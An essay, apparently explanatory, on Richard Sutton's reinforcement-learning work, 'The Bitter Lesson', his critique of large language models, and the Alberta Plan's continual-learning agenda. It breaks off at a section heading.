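# Richard Sutton on the Bitter Lesson, Learning from Experience and AI Succession

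## Reinforcement learning and the Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta in Canada and a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. He began working on it in the late 1970s at the University of Massachusetts Amherst with Andrew Barto, his doctoral supervisor. The two shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize. ACM (2025), the professional society that gives the award, named temporal-difference learning as their foremost contribution. It also credited them with policy gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour step by step in the direction that raises its reward. Their textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (1998), is still the standard one. Sutton worked at AT&T's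 laboratory from 1998 to 2002, moved to Alberta in 2003 and was also a research scientist at DeepMind from 2017 to 2023. By mid-2026 he had founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed, and the two explained their plans in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

In March 2019 Sutton posted "The Bitter Lesson", a short essay about how AI research makes progress. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (2025), called it perhaps the most influential essay in the history of AI. Sutton had spent some forty years on reinforcement learning when he posted it, and the essay is easier to judge with some understanding of that field.

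### How a reinforcement learner learns

The learner is an agent, a program that observes its surroundings, acts, and observes again. At each step it also receives a number called a reward, and it tries to maximize the total over time. In chess the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for everything else, including every move before the end. Nobody tells the agent which move was right, whereas in supervised learning a program learns from examples that people have labelled with the desired output. The agent has to find out how good each move is by trying it, so it must sometimes try moves other than the one that looks best.

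The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in a given situation. Its value function is a learned prediction of the total future reward from that situation. With the chess reward above, that prediction is the probability of winning. Sutton usually describes an agent as having two more parts, perception and a transition model. Perception works out what the current situation is, and the transition model is the agent's learned knowledge of what will follow from its actions.

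The hard part of reinforcement learning is that rewards can come long after the actions that produced them. A chess game can last dozens of moves with a single reward at the end, which makes it difficult to tell which moves led to it. Temporal-difference learning handles this by adjusting a prediction of future reward towards the reward just received plus the next prediction. Sutton explained to Patel that when a chess player takes a piece, the player's expectation of winning goes up, and the rise immediately reinforces the move that led to the capture.

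Suppose the agent gives itself a 0.5 chance of winning before the capture and 0.7 after it. The game is still going, so the reward r is 0. The discount γ, which sets how much later reward counts against immediate reward, is 1. The step size α, the fraction of the gap that the agent closes in one update, is 0.1. The rule is:

V(before) ← V(before) + α × [r + γ × V(after) − V(before)]

0.5 + 0.1 × [0 + 1 × 0.7 − 0.5] = 0.52

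The quantity in brackets, 0.2, is the temporal-difference error. If the agent meets the same position a second time and again reaches a position worth 0.7, the earlier prediction rises to 0.538, and further repeats move it closer to 0.7. A method that waited for the final result would learn nothing until the game ended. It would then move the prediction to 0.55 after a win or 0.45 after a loss, so the update would also reflect every good or bad move played later. The weakness of temporal-difference learning is that the 0.7 is itself only an estimate. If the capture led into a trap, the agent first raises the earlier prediction wrongly, and corrects it only as better predictions for later positions are used to update those for earlier ones.

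### The argument of the essay

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Sutton argues that most AI researchers work as though the computation available to them were fixed. This is nearly true over the life of one project, so the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what the researcher knows about the subject. Doing so helps, and Sutton adds that it is personally satisfying. But far more computation becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical project. If computation per dollar doubles every two years, a general method that needs a hundred times as much computation to match a hand-built program will catch up in about thirteen years.

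Sutton's argument depends on the claim that hand-built programs gain less from cheaper computing than more general methods do. One reason is that building in human knowledge complicates a method in ways that leave it less able to exploit extra computation. Another is that time spent on one approach is taken from the other, and researchers become attached to what they have invested in. The knowledge-based approach therefore plateaus and may even hold the field back, until a breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, which uses search (looking ahead through huge numbers of possibilities) or learning. In Sutton's view, these are the two families of method that can make use of more computation without limit. The lesson is bitter because the winning approach beats the one that researchers had preferred.

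### Chess, Go, speech and vision

The essay's first example is IBM's Deep Blue beating the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Sutton credits massive, deep search, and recalls that researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of chess were "not good losers". But search was not solely responsible for the win. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe strong chess programs, including Deep Blue, as relying on a good deal of chess knowledge too. The programs evaluated positions by features that human grandmasters had handcrafted, and their search used many chess-specific shortcuts.

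The better chess example came twenty years later and is the subject of that paper. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules and played random moves at first. It played against itself and trained a neural network to predict both good moves and the final result. After four hours of training it had overtaken Stockfish, a champion chess program, and in a hundred-game match it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, so learning had replaced much of the search. Training took a lot of computing power, including 5,000 specialised processors just to generate the practice games.

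Go followed the essay's pattern more closely. For years programmers used human knowledge to cope with the game's enormous number of possible positions, but their programs came nowhere near the best players. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, describes how the programs that succeeded relied less and less on human knowledge. AlphaGo learned at first from databases of human games. AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone, though it still used one fact supplied by its designers, that rotating or reflecting a Go board does not change who is winning. AlphaZero did not use even that fact, and Silver and colleagues report that it won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

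Sutton told Patel that he found all this gratifying, and he traces it back to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro built with temporal-difference learning. He also said that AlphaZero used temporal-difference learning, whereas AlphaGo had waited for final outcomes. That seems to conflict with the AlphaZero paper, which describes training the value estimates on the final result of each game. AlphaZero is therefore excellent evidence for learning from self-play but weaker evidence for temporal-difference learning, Sutton's best-known method.

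In the 1970s, the US defence research agency DARPA ran a speech recognition competition. Some entrants programmed in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the output of an unseen chain of states and estimate the probabilities statistically. The statistical systems won, and statistical methods gradually came to dominate language processing. Deep learning later continued this trend with more computation and larger training sets. Computer vision changed in a similar way. Early researchers programmed systems to look for edges, simple solid shapes, or "SIFT features", a hand-designed way of describing distinctive patches of an image. Modern networks learn their own features and perform much better. *Learning the Bitter Lesson* (2024) used language models to grade two decades of titles and abstracts from a leading vision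 conference, and found a clear shift towards general learning methods and heavier computation. These results show how research changed, but they can't settle whether the essay correctly explains why.

Sutton also picked the four cases himself. He doesn't count the general methods that failed to progress as computers improved, or the cases where built-in knowledge remained useful. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised machine-learning models, makes a related complaint that both camps have relied on assertion and isolated demonstrations for most of the debate.

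### What designers should build in

Sutton ends the essay with a bolder claim, that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He writes that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, other agents or symmetries. These are all part of the outside world, whose complexity is endless, so designers who build in some of it will always leave more out. He argues that they should build in only methods of discovery, which the agent can use to find good approximations itself. Sutton wants agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

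For most everyday knowledge this seems right. It would be hard to write down everything a child knows about cups, for example. But symmetries fit the list less well, because some are exact and take one line to state, such as the fact that rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy. *The Illusion of Replacement* describes an experiment by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh on networks that predict the forces between atoms. Networks with the physical symmetries built in kept their advantage as scale grew, and how fast networks improved with scale depended on their design. On a strict reading of Sutton's essay, that advantage should have faded. The evidence is mixed, since AlphaZero didn't need the symmetries of the Go board. Still, the most likely lesson is narrower than Sutton's: built-in knowledge does harm when it is rough or incomplete, but an exact constraint can keep helping as scale grows.

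### History, forecast and advice

People who argue about "The Bitter Lesson" are often arguing about different claims. The historical claim is that over 70 years, general methods that exploit computation beat methods that relied on researchers' knowledge. The four cases support this reasonably well, with the reservation about Deep Blue. The forecast that general methods will keep winning also depends on computation getting still cheaper and on the learner having something to learn from, which a board game provides but much of the world does not. The advice to researchers to work on methods that scale depends further on what they want, since a team that must ship a speech recogniser next year may be right to hire a phonetician.

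Sutton's essay says that human knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other", but complains that in practice they tend to. It does not say that scale is all you need. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a study of efficient network design, traces that slogan to the essay's reception and argues that scale is necessary but insufficient. In 2026 Sutton told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning should work together, and that AI does need "fancy algorithms", provided they "scale with computation". He also said that the essay came out of long experience, including the years when hand-written symbolic rules dominated AI, and that he had been giving versions of it as talks for at least a year beforehand.

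There is now decent evidence for this more careful version. By one estimate, better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of these gains by swapping components in and out of small models. Most of the improvements they tested raised efficiency less than twofold each, and less than tenfold together. The big exception was the move from the LSTM, an older network that reads text one piece at a time, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grew with computation, from about 8-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a more demanding one. That change, plus a better rule for dividing computation between model size and data, accounts for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct,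 measured on a logarithmic scale. The percentage is uncertain because the team extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), far smaller than commercial ones. But the pattern fits Sutton's restatement well, since ingenuity mattered a great deal and most of its benefit came from ideas that improve with scale.

### Whose ingenuity, and at what cost?

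The roboticist Rodney Brooks published the best-known reply, *A Better Lesson* (2019), within a week. He argued that researchers had only moved the human knowledge to other parts of a system's development. Convolutional networks, the great success of machine vision, work because people designed the front end to recognise an object wherever it appears in the frame. Making a network learn that from scratch would take many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the architecture, devise the training regime and label the images, and Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to ignore this work. He also thought that building in more human knowledge would help. One vision network had classified a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, a mistake humans don't make because they know that stop signs are red and can see the red in any light.

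Sutton had mentioned that modern vision systems keep convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", but he did not discuss how much that concedes. That a cat is still a cat on the left of the picture is knowledge about the visual world, which people built into these systems. Brooks's objection is weaker on architecture and training, because someone who invents a better learning algorithm is using the kind of ingenuity Sutton recommends.

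Brooks also objected to the cost of computation. Moore's law, the steady doubling of computation on a chip, was slowing. A self-driving car needed about 2,500 watts for its computing, while a brain needs 20. Only very large companies could afford to train the biggest networks, and he did not think this could last. That prediction has done badly, as Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation behind notable models has grown about fourfold a year. But the estimate also supports Brooks's objection, because doubling every two years yields growth of only 1.4-fold a year. Much of the rest has to come from spending more, whereas the essay's explanation was that computation gets cheaper, not that rich companies buy more of it. Brooks was also right about who would benefit, since Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with the most computation.

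Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, separates a "hard" reading of the essay, that scale is all you need, from a "soft" one, that approaches built on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches built on computation. Even the soft reading leaves a gap, because the essay covers the knowledge of the researchers who build a system but not the knowledge in the data. In chess and Go, a program can generate any number of games, choose where to practise, and get equally reliable information from every game. But people have to write text, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. Rogers concludes that dependence on people is unavoidable where human knowledge is itself a large part of what a system has to model.

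This is the most damaging of the objections, and the essay's own speech example strengthens it. Sutton counted "learning on huge training sets" as a victory for computation, although those sets were full of human speech and transcription. The 2019 essay leaves unclear whether data from people counts as computation or as human knowledge. Large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained first to predict human text, look like the lesson's greatest success if such data counts as computation, but like the next methods to be surpassed if it counts as human knowledge.

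Sutton does not treat the forecast as a law either. In 2025 Patel suggested to him that painstaking hand-built solutions might become worthwhile once AI systems can do the research themselves. The lesson favours computation because computation grows exponentially and the supply of human researchers does not, but the supply of AI researchers would grow with computation. Sutton at first resisted, pointing out that AlphaZero had improved on its predecessor by dropping human knowledge, but then he dropped the objection. He called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" that need not hold for the next 70 years just because it held for the last 70. He still uses it as a guide. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he began the lecture, at MIT, by describing his quest for an agent whose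 mind "contains nothing specific to the world", though he later allowed that designers can build in some domain knowledge.

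## Why Sutton calls large language models a dead end

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, describes "The Bitter Lesson" as almost a "biblical text" among people who build LLMs. They ask whether a new idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it automatically benefits from added computation, and they assume that LLMs are. Sutton doubts this and explained why in his September 2025 interview with Patel.

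The phrase "dead end" comes from Patel, who used it in the interview's title, its introduction and a chapter heading. When discussing LLMs, Sutton says that trying to get by without a goal is "exactly starting in the wrong place", and that he expects systems that learn from experience to supersede LLMs. The Tech later attributed "dead end" to him without saying where he had used it. At the MIT lecture it was reporting on, he said only that we have to see whether LLMs will be superseded. A technology can be superseded without having been a dead end, because it may have been a useful step towards its successor.

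### Predicting people and predicting events

Sutton first claims that an LLM can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He says LLMs only mimic people, who do have models of the world. Patel replied that a program could hardly reproduce the internet's text without building a model of the world.

Patel makes the stronger argument in this exchange. Text contains many reports of what happened, and a program that reliably predicts the last line of a lab report must have learned something about how such experiments turn out. But it can't learn the consequences of its own actions this way, because the text already exists and the program's guesses don't change what comes next.

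Sutton also argued that LLMs are never surprised. Patel pointed out that you can ask one what a user is likely to say next. Sutton answered that the model will respond but won't change if the user says something else. Patel asked whether next-token prediction isn't already a guess followed by an update on the surprise.

During pretraining, a language model's predictions are checked against the actual text. The model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token. The penalty is 2.3 for a probability of 0.1 and 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, and training shifts the weights to reduce it. Sutton argued that the next token is an action, because it is what the model should say, and that the model has no comparable prediction of how the world will respond.

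Patel's other example was a model that tries one approach to a mathematics problem, identifies it as wrong and starts again, all within its context window (the text it can take into account at once). Sutton repeated that LLMs make no changes in response to what happens. That is true of their weights, but a model that drops an approach because it failed has changed its behaviour.

### Goals, ground truth and priors

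Sutton likes a definition of intelligence from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI: the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Patel proposed next-token prediction as the LLM's goal. Sutton rejected this because a real goal involves changing the world, and a system that only predicts tokens has no effect on which ones arrive. Without a goal, he argued, there is no right thing to say, and so no ground truth to check against. Since a prior is an initial belief about what is true, he concluded that pretraining can't supply one.

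A commenter on the LessWrong post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* objected that the goals needn't be the agent's own, since we can imagine an intelligent servant. Sutton should find this easy to accept, because he told Patel that the reward function is arbitrary and could be winning at chess or, for a squirrel, getting nuts. So a pretrained model that developers reward for writing programs that pass their tests has a goal in the sense that reinforcement learning requires.

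Patel argued for starting from an LLM because imitation lets a model get some answers right, which gives reinforcement learning some successes to reward. As a made-up example, suppose a proof takes 20 steps, with ten options at each step and only one of them right. An agent that chooses at random will succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts, so in practice it never receives a reward. If pretraining has taught it to choose correctly 80% of the time, it will succeed about once in 87 attempts. AlphaZero didn't need this help because every game ends in a result, even when both players move at random.

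Sutton's argument about priors fails for a pretrained model that later receives rewards. He agreed that people can supply prior knowledge in reinforcement learning because reward provides a way to check it, and such a model meets this condition even though it acquired the knowledge first. When Patel asked again why one couldn't start with an LLM, Sutton gave a different answer. He said that starting with human knowledge never has to be bad but in practice always has been, and he speculated that researchers get psychologically locked into it. This answer assumes that the pattern will continue, so it is only as strong as the historical case made in "The Bitter Lesson".

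### Learning after release

Sutton's complaint that LLMs stop learning once they are in use is much stronger. Patel's example was a new employee, who becomes useful by picking up clients' preferences and how the company works. Sutton said nobody could teach all of this in advance, because the world is too big. An LLM can hold some of it in its context window, but Sutton wants the agent to learn it in its weights.

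In 2026, Sonya Huang of Sequoia Capital suggested that assistants do learn, through stored memories and context. Sutton replied, "Their weights never change." His co-founder Javed allowed for exceptions such as the coding tool Cursor, which updates its autocomplete model using data from many users at once. But Javed wants to be able to teach his own copy something specific, without competing with 100,000 other people over what it learns. He compared this with people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they relearn how by watching their feet.

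Javed also said that developers can do as much pretraining as they want, and that the only big disagreement is over what happens afterwards. That is a much smaller objection than Sutton's in 2025, when he rejected the idea of pretraining as a prior. But Javed still thinks developers would have to train a new foundation model from scratch with different algorithms, rather than build on existing LLMs.

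### Do people learn by imitation?

Sutton supports his view of LLMs by claiming that no animal learns from examples of desired behaviour. He says infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them which muscles to use. He considers school a late and unusual exception, and says "squirrels don't go to school". Patel objects that children clearly do imitate, for example when they try to copy the sounds their mother makes.

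They were partly arguing about different things. In supervised learning, the learner receives the correct output itself. A child who hears "Paris" receives only a sound, and has to discover the muscle movements that reproduce it. Javed told Sequoia Capital that if he moved his mouth, tongue and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does, a different sound would come out. So children can copy a result while learning the movements by trial and error. But an LLM outputs text, and people have already written text that it can copy directly. Sutton's point shows that LLMs learn differently from children, but not that the way LLMs learn can't work.

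Patel then brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who studies how culture accumulates. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes many steps, from making bait to processing the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone, and no individual could reason them all out. Young hunters have to copy their elders and perhaps make small adjustments. Sutton said he thought about it the same way, but called imitation "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". In agreeing, he conceded more than he seemed to notice, because if what separates people from squirrels depends on copying, copying matters a great deal to anyone who wants a machine that can do science. Sutton can fairly reply that somebody had to discover each step of the seal hunt before anyone could copy it.

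### Human data and the Bitter Lesson

Sutton's view of LLMs in light of "The Bitter Lesson" is more generous than the title of Patel's interview suggests. He told Sequoia Capital that they are a positive example at first, because they let developers turn enormous amounts of computation into ability by learning from the internet, but become a negative one when internet data runs out and reliance on human knowledge starts to hold them back. He had made a similar point to Patel, adding that putting more human knowledge into LLMs makes them better and so "feels good", which is also how the essay describes the trap of relying on human knowledge.

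AI companies hope to escape the limit with synthetic data, which programs generate. Sutton called this "just a big mistake" because any such program is small compared with the immense world, so the data will be wrong in ways that matter. For example, an agent can't learn from a simulator what is going on in the mind of the person it's talking to. Huang objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation, with good results. Javed asked how many engineers it took to build those simulators and to correct them whenever they failed to match the road. He thinks the bottleneck is that people have to decide what good data looks like. Experts would first have to work out the right data for a drone that navigates by echolocation, unless the drone could learn from its own flights.

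"A big mistake" is hard to reconcile with how LLMs have improved. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) describes how he and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did, and that the data improved mainly through better filtering and better ways of making synthetic data. The comparison leaves out the biggest advance in design, the transformer, which was invented earlier. Javed's point about the bottleneck still holds, because people did this work. But Patel says they were machine-learning researchers who needed no expertise in other fields. If AI can take over such work, the bottleneck could disappear without any agent learning from the physical world.

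Sutton also told Sequoia Capital that LLMs are "an amazing scientific breakthrough" in the use of language, which he had not expected from neural networks. He objects that people treat language as the whole of intelligence, when he guesses it's "like 20 percent or a quarter". In 2025 he had given language a smaller role, calling it "a small veneer on the surface" of human intelligence.

### Second thoughts and ghosts

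Within days of releasing the interview, Patel (2025), in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, restated Sutton's case in a form he found more convincing. In this version, LLMs learn nothing from the computation used to run them, and their training depends on a supply of human data that can't grow to match demand. Patel accepted these as real gaps but still thought that imitation and reinforcement learning lie on a continuum. He had suggested to Sutton that next-token prediction is a kind of reinforcement learning with a very short horizon, in which the model gets immediate feedback on each guess. His piece also compares pretraining to fossil fuels, which can run out and still be a necessary stage on the way to something better. This is a good answer to the claim that LLMs are a dead end, but a poor answer to the claim that they will be superseded, because fossil fuels are meant to be replaced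 too.

Karpathy also granted part of the criticism. According to TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025), he agrees that LLMs are not a single clean algorithm that one could let loose on the world, and that the field may be exploiting old ideas too much and exploring too little. But he doubts that AlphaZero or animals show that Sutton's alternative would work, because Go is a closed game with fixed rules and evolution has already equipped animals with a great deal before they start learning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, summarises the point about animals as an evolutionary "outer loop" around what an animal learns in its lifetime.

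Developers can't rerun evolution, so they train models to imitate people instead. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Karpathy calls these models "ghosts or spirits" because they are fully digital, mimic humans, and start from a different point in the space of possible intelligences. He thinks developers should make them more like animals over time. An agent that starts with no knowledge of the world faces a serious problem, because it would have to do some of evolution's work in one lifetime. Sutton's answer is that one digital agent could learn about the world once, and developers could then copy it as the starting point for the next. He told Patel that this would be a huge saving, and much more important than learning from people. The first agent would still have to learn from scratch.

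Others have sided with Sutton. The Tech groups him with Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, who has raised over a billion dollars for a laboratory that works on alternatives to language models. A commenter on the LessWrong post proposed a test in which plausible but subtly wrong theories replace everything in the training data about the origin of life, and predicted that the LLM would slavishly repeat them. It probably would, but so would a student who had only those textbooks. The student could then run an experiment, however. An LLM with laboratory tools could run one too, but according to Sutton's criticism, its weights would not change afterwards.

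### Novel and good

In June 2026 Sutton applied his argument to scientific discovery in a recorded speech, *AI Creativity and Discovery*. It opens with an old joke about a reviewer who finds a researcher's work both novel and good, except that the good parts aren't novel and the novel parts aren't good. He thinks this describes generative AI exactly. In his view, output that follows the training data is good because people or nature made the data good, while output that departs from the data does so at random and is usually a hallucination.

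For Sutton, discovery means trying many things and keeping what works. It requires variation, evaluation and selective retention, and he finds all three in natural selection, the scientific method and reinforcement learning. Generative AI has variation, because it generates words partly at random. But pretraining by supervised learning leaves it with no way to evaluate its output at runtime, so it can't select the best. A person can evaluate the output instead, for example by asking for ten pictures and picking one, but a fully autonomous system needs an explicit goal that it can use itself.

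Sutton says that some language models "have been augmented" beyond supervised learning, and that the limitation he describes applies only to the extent that they have not. He lists AlphaProof, a system for proving theorems, and Claude Code, a programming agent built on an LLM, among the systems that have found things both novel and good. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* makes the same distinction and adds that nobody knows how far such systems can go beyond programming, games and other tasks with clear tests.

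Even the narrow claim goes too far in one respect. An idea can combine two known results in a way that nobody has tried, and it may be good before anyone has checked it. Evaluation lets a system recognise and keep the idea, but the generator had to produce it first. Sutton replies that creativity includes recognising value. That is a reasonable definition, but it doesn't show that whatever a generator adds to its sources must be random.

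### The mathematics of 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. A proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, followed in October. Human experts have worked through that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), which quotes a mathematician calling the implications "staggering".

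A proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, followed on November 20. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found it by working with Claude, the company's LLM. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checkers. Romero (2026) notes in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

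Sutton had exempted mathematics well before this. When Patel raised the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, Sutton said mathematics is more like standard planning and a system can have the goal of finding a proof, whereas "the empirical world has to be learned". In 2026 he told Sequoia Capital that in games and mathematics "we know the model". The rules of Go determine what each move does, and Lean determines what each step of a proof does. He said AI has yet to learn a model of the world and then plan with it, though he suspected there might be a counterexample. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built from abstractions the agent has discovered itself. DeepMind's MuZero, which learned to predict the parts of a game that mattered for planning, looks like a counterexample to Sutton's broader claim.

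The proofs don't refute Sutton's speech. They had a clear goal and a mechanical way to check the result, which he says discovery needs, and they had some human direction. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

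The proofs are much stronger evidence against what Sutton told Patel about priors. Lean can check whether a step is valid, but it can't identify which of the endless valid steps are worth taking. Before Claude worked on the problem, Anthropic had trained it on human text, including mathematics, and then trained it further. Nobody can tell from a finished proof how much the pretraining on human text contributed, but the result does show that a system that starts from human text can prove something no human had proved. Sutton had also suggested that LLMs' correct answers might not show good generalisation, since nobody knows what is in their training data. That explanation is hard to apply to a theorem that nobody had proved. A system trained without any human mathematics may still do better one day, as AlphaZero did in Go.

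AI's progress in mathematics also changed Patel's forecast. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects it by 2030, and AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. OpenAI's system had solved Navier–Stokes in 88 hours, only three years after LLMs struggled to add four-digit numbers. The philosopher Toby Ord cautions that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without this ability, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does, because laboratories want methods that measurably improve their models, even if nobody understands why they work.

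If Patel is right, Sutton's exemption covers the field that matters most for what comes next. Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that the hard part of AI research is turning a fuzzy aim into a measure that a system can't game. Her objection is close to Sutton's point that evaluation has to come from somewhere. One of the measures Patel offers in reply is how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, but Sutton doesn't consider predicting text a goal. Another is how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, where Patel admits that people are still far ahead.

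Patel has not changed his view that LLMs fail to learn after release. He says that he has spent a year and a half arguing that models lack basic learning abilities, and that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". He expects automated researchers to make up for this by compressing years of progress into one year. LLMs might then help invent the continual learner that replaces them, in which case Sutton would be right that they will be superseded but mistaken that they were the wrong place to start.

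## The Alberta Plan and agents that learn from experience

*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022), published before ChatGPT came out, sets out a research programme for the following five to ten years. Sutton wrote it with Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski, his colleagues at the University of Alberta and at DeepMind's office in the province. The three want to build long-lived agents that learn to predict and control the signals they receive from a world far more complex than themselves. Their aim is to understand intelligence, and they leave applications for later.

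### Four commitments

The plan's first principle is that the agent learns only from ordinary experience, meaning its own observations, actions and rewards, without special training sets, human assistance or access to the inner workings of its world. Sutton and colleagues accept that human input can improve a system, but they give it low priority, in line with "The Bitter Lesson".

Sutton and colleagues also commit to "temporal uniformity", meaning that the agent's algorithms treat every moment alike. Unlike an LLM, the agent has no separate training period, so if it learns or plans at all, it does so at every step. They describe this as partly a self-imposed discipline, and concede that breaking it may sometimes be useful.

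The remaining two commitments are less unusual. One is to account for limits on computation. An agent that has to react within a tenth of a second may not have time to find the best plan, so it may need to take an action that delays the decision while it keeps thinking. The other is to study worlds that contain other intelligent agents, including people the agent might help to think and act more effectively.

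### One time step

A robot that delivers parcels in an office building, for example, might receive a reward of 10 for each delivery and lose 1 every minute.

At each step, perception uses the new camera image to update the state, a summary of the agent's past experience. The robot needs this summary because a corridor on the third floor may look exactly like one on the fourth. The policy uses the state to choose an action, such as turning left. The value function predicts future reward from the new state, and this prediction helps the agent judge the action it just took. The agent then learns from the latest events by adjusting all its parts, including its transition model.

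Planning runs in the background because it is too slow to finish in one step. The agent imagines an action, the transition model predicts the next state and reward, and the value function rates the outcome. This lets the agent improve its policy without trying the action. Sutton and colleagues say that perception is perhaps the part they understand least, and that how an agent should learn it is an open question.

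The plan's twelve steps build this agent up from its parts. Steps 1 and 2 cover learning from given features of the input and then finding new ones, in the simplest possible setting. Steps 3 to 6 extend those methods to predicting and controlling events over time, still without a transition model. Steps 7 to 9 add the model and planning, and include a first complete prototype that may be "not all that impressive". In steps 10 and 11 the agent creates its own abstractions, and in step 12 it amplifies the intelligence of a person or another agent. Researchers can work on the steps in any order, but following the sequence brings up the hard problems early, in their simplest form.

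### A separate step size for each weight

Step 1 looks almost trivial. The agent predicts a number by multiplying each input feature by a weight and adding up the results. After seeing the right answer, it corrects each weight:

new weight = old weight + step size × error × feature

Usually an engineer picks one step size for all the weights. Sutton and colleagues want an algorithm to set a separate one for each.

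Suppose the robot uses two features to predict how long it will wait for the lift, whether it is lunchtime and whether someone has just polished the floor. Both are true today, so both features equal 1, and the prediction is 10 seconds too short. A shared step size of 0.1 raises each weight by 1, so the polish gets as much credit as lunchtime. Step sizes of 0.19 for lunchtime and 0.01 for the polish raise the weights by 1.9 and 0.1. The total correction is the same, but nearly all of it goes to lunchtime, the feature that matters.

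The agent has to discover which feature that is. One of the algorithms the plan builds on, published by Sutton in 1992, raises a weight's step size when successive corrections push the weight in the same direction and lowers it when they cancel out. Sutton now wants step sizes to be learned throughout the agent. *The OaK Architecture* (2025), an announcement from Amii, Alberta's machine intelligence institute, describes a design in which every learned weight has its own learned step size. This could also protect old knowledge, since a weight with a tiny step size hardly changes.

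### Networks that stop learning

Deep networks, which have several layers, pose a more serious problem. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), a *Nature* paper that Sutton co-wrote, showed that standard deep networks gradually lose their ability to learn.

The team turned ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of tasks called Continual ImageNet. In each task, the network had to tell two kinds of object apart. One task might be to tell cats from houses, and the next, stop signs from school buses. The 1,000 kinds of object yield about half a million pairs. The network made 250 passes through 1,200 training images for each task, and the team then tested it on 200 new ones. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, so a falling score meant the network had become worse at learning.

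The networks got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and some did worse. Dohare's *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version, reported a fall from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Guessing would score 50%, so the network was still learning.

A network that has lost plasticity struggles to learn any new task, whether or not it remembers old ones. Catastrophic forgetting is a different problem, in which a network does badly on old material after learning something new, though it may be able to learn that material again. Continual ImageNet doesn't measure forgetting, because the team tested each task only once, straight after training on it.

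The problem can be even worse in reinforcement learning. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk using PPO, a standard algorithm that developers have also used to train LLMs on human feedback. The robot's performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, even though nothing in its environment had changed. After 20 million steps it was failing every time. Most of the units in its network (simple elements that loosely resemble neurons) had gone dormant, and the weights had kept growing.

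### Replacing little-used units

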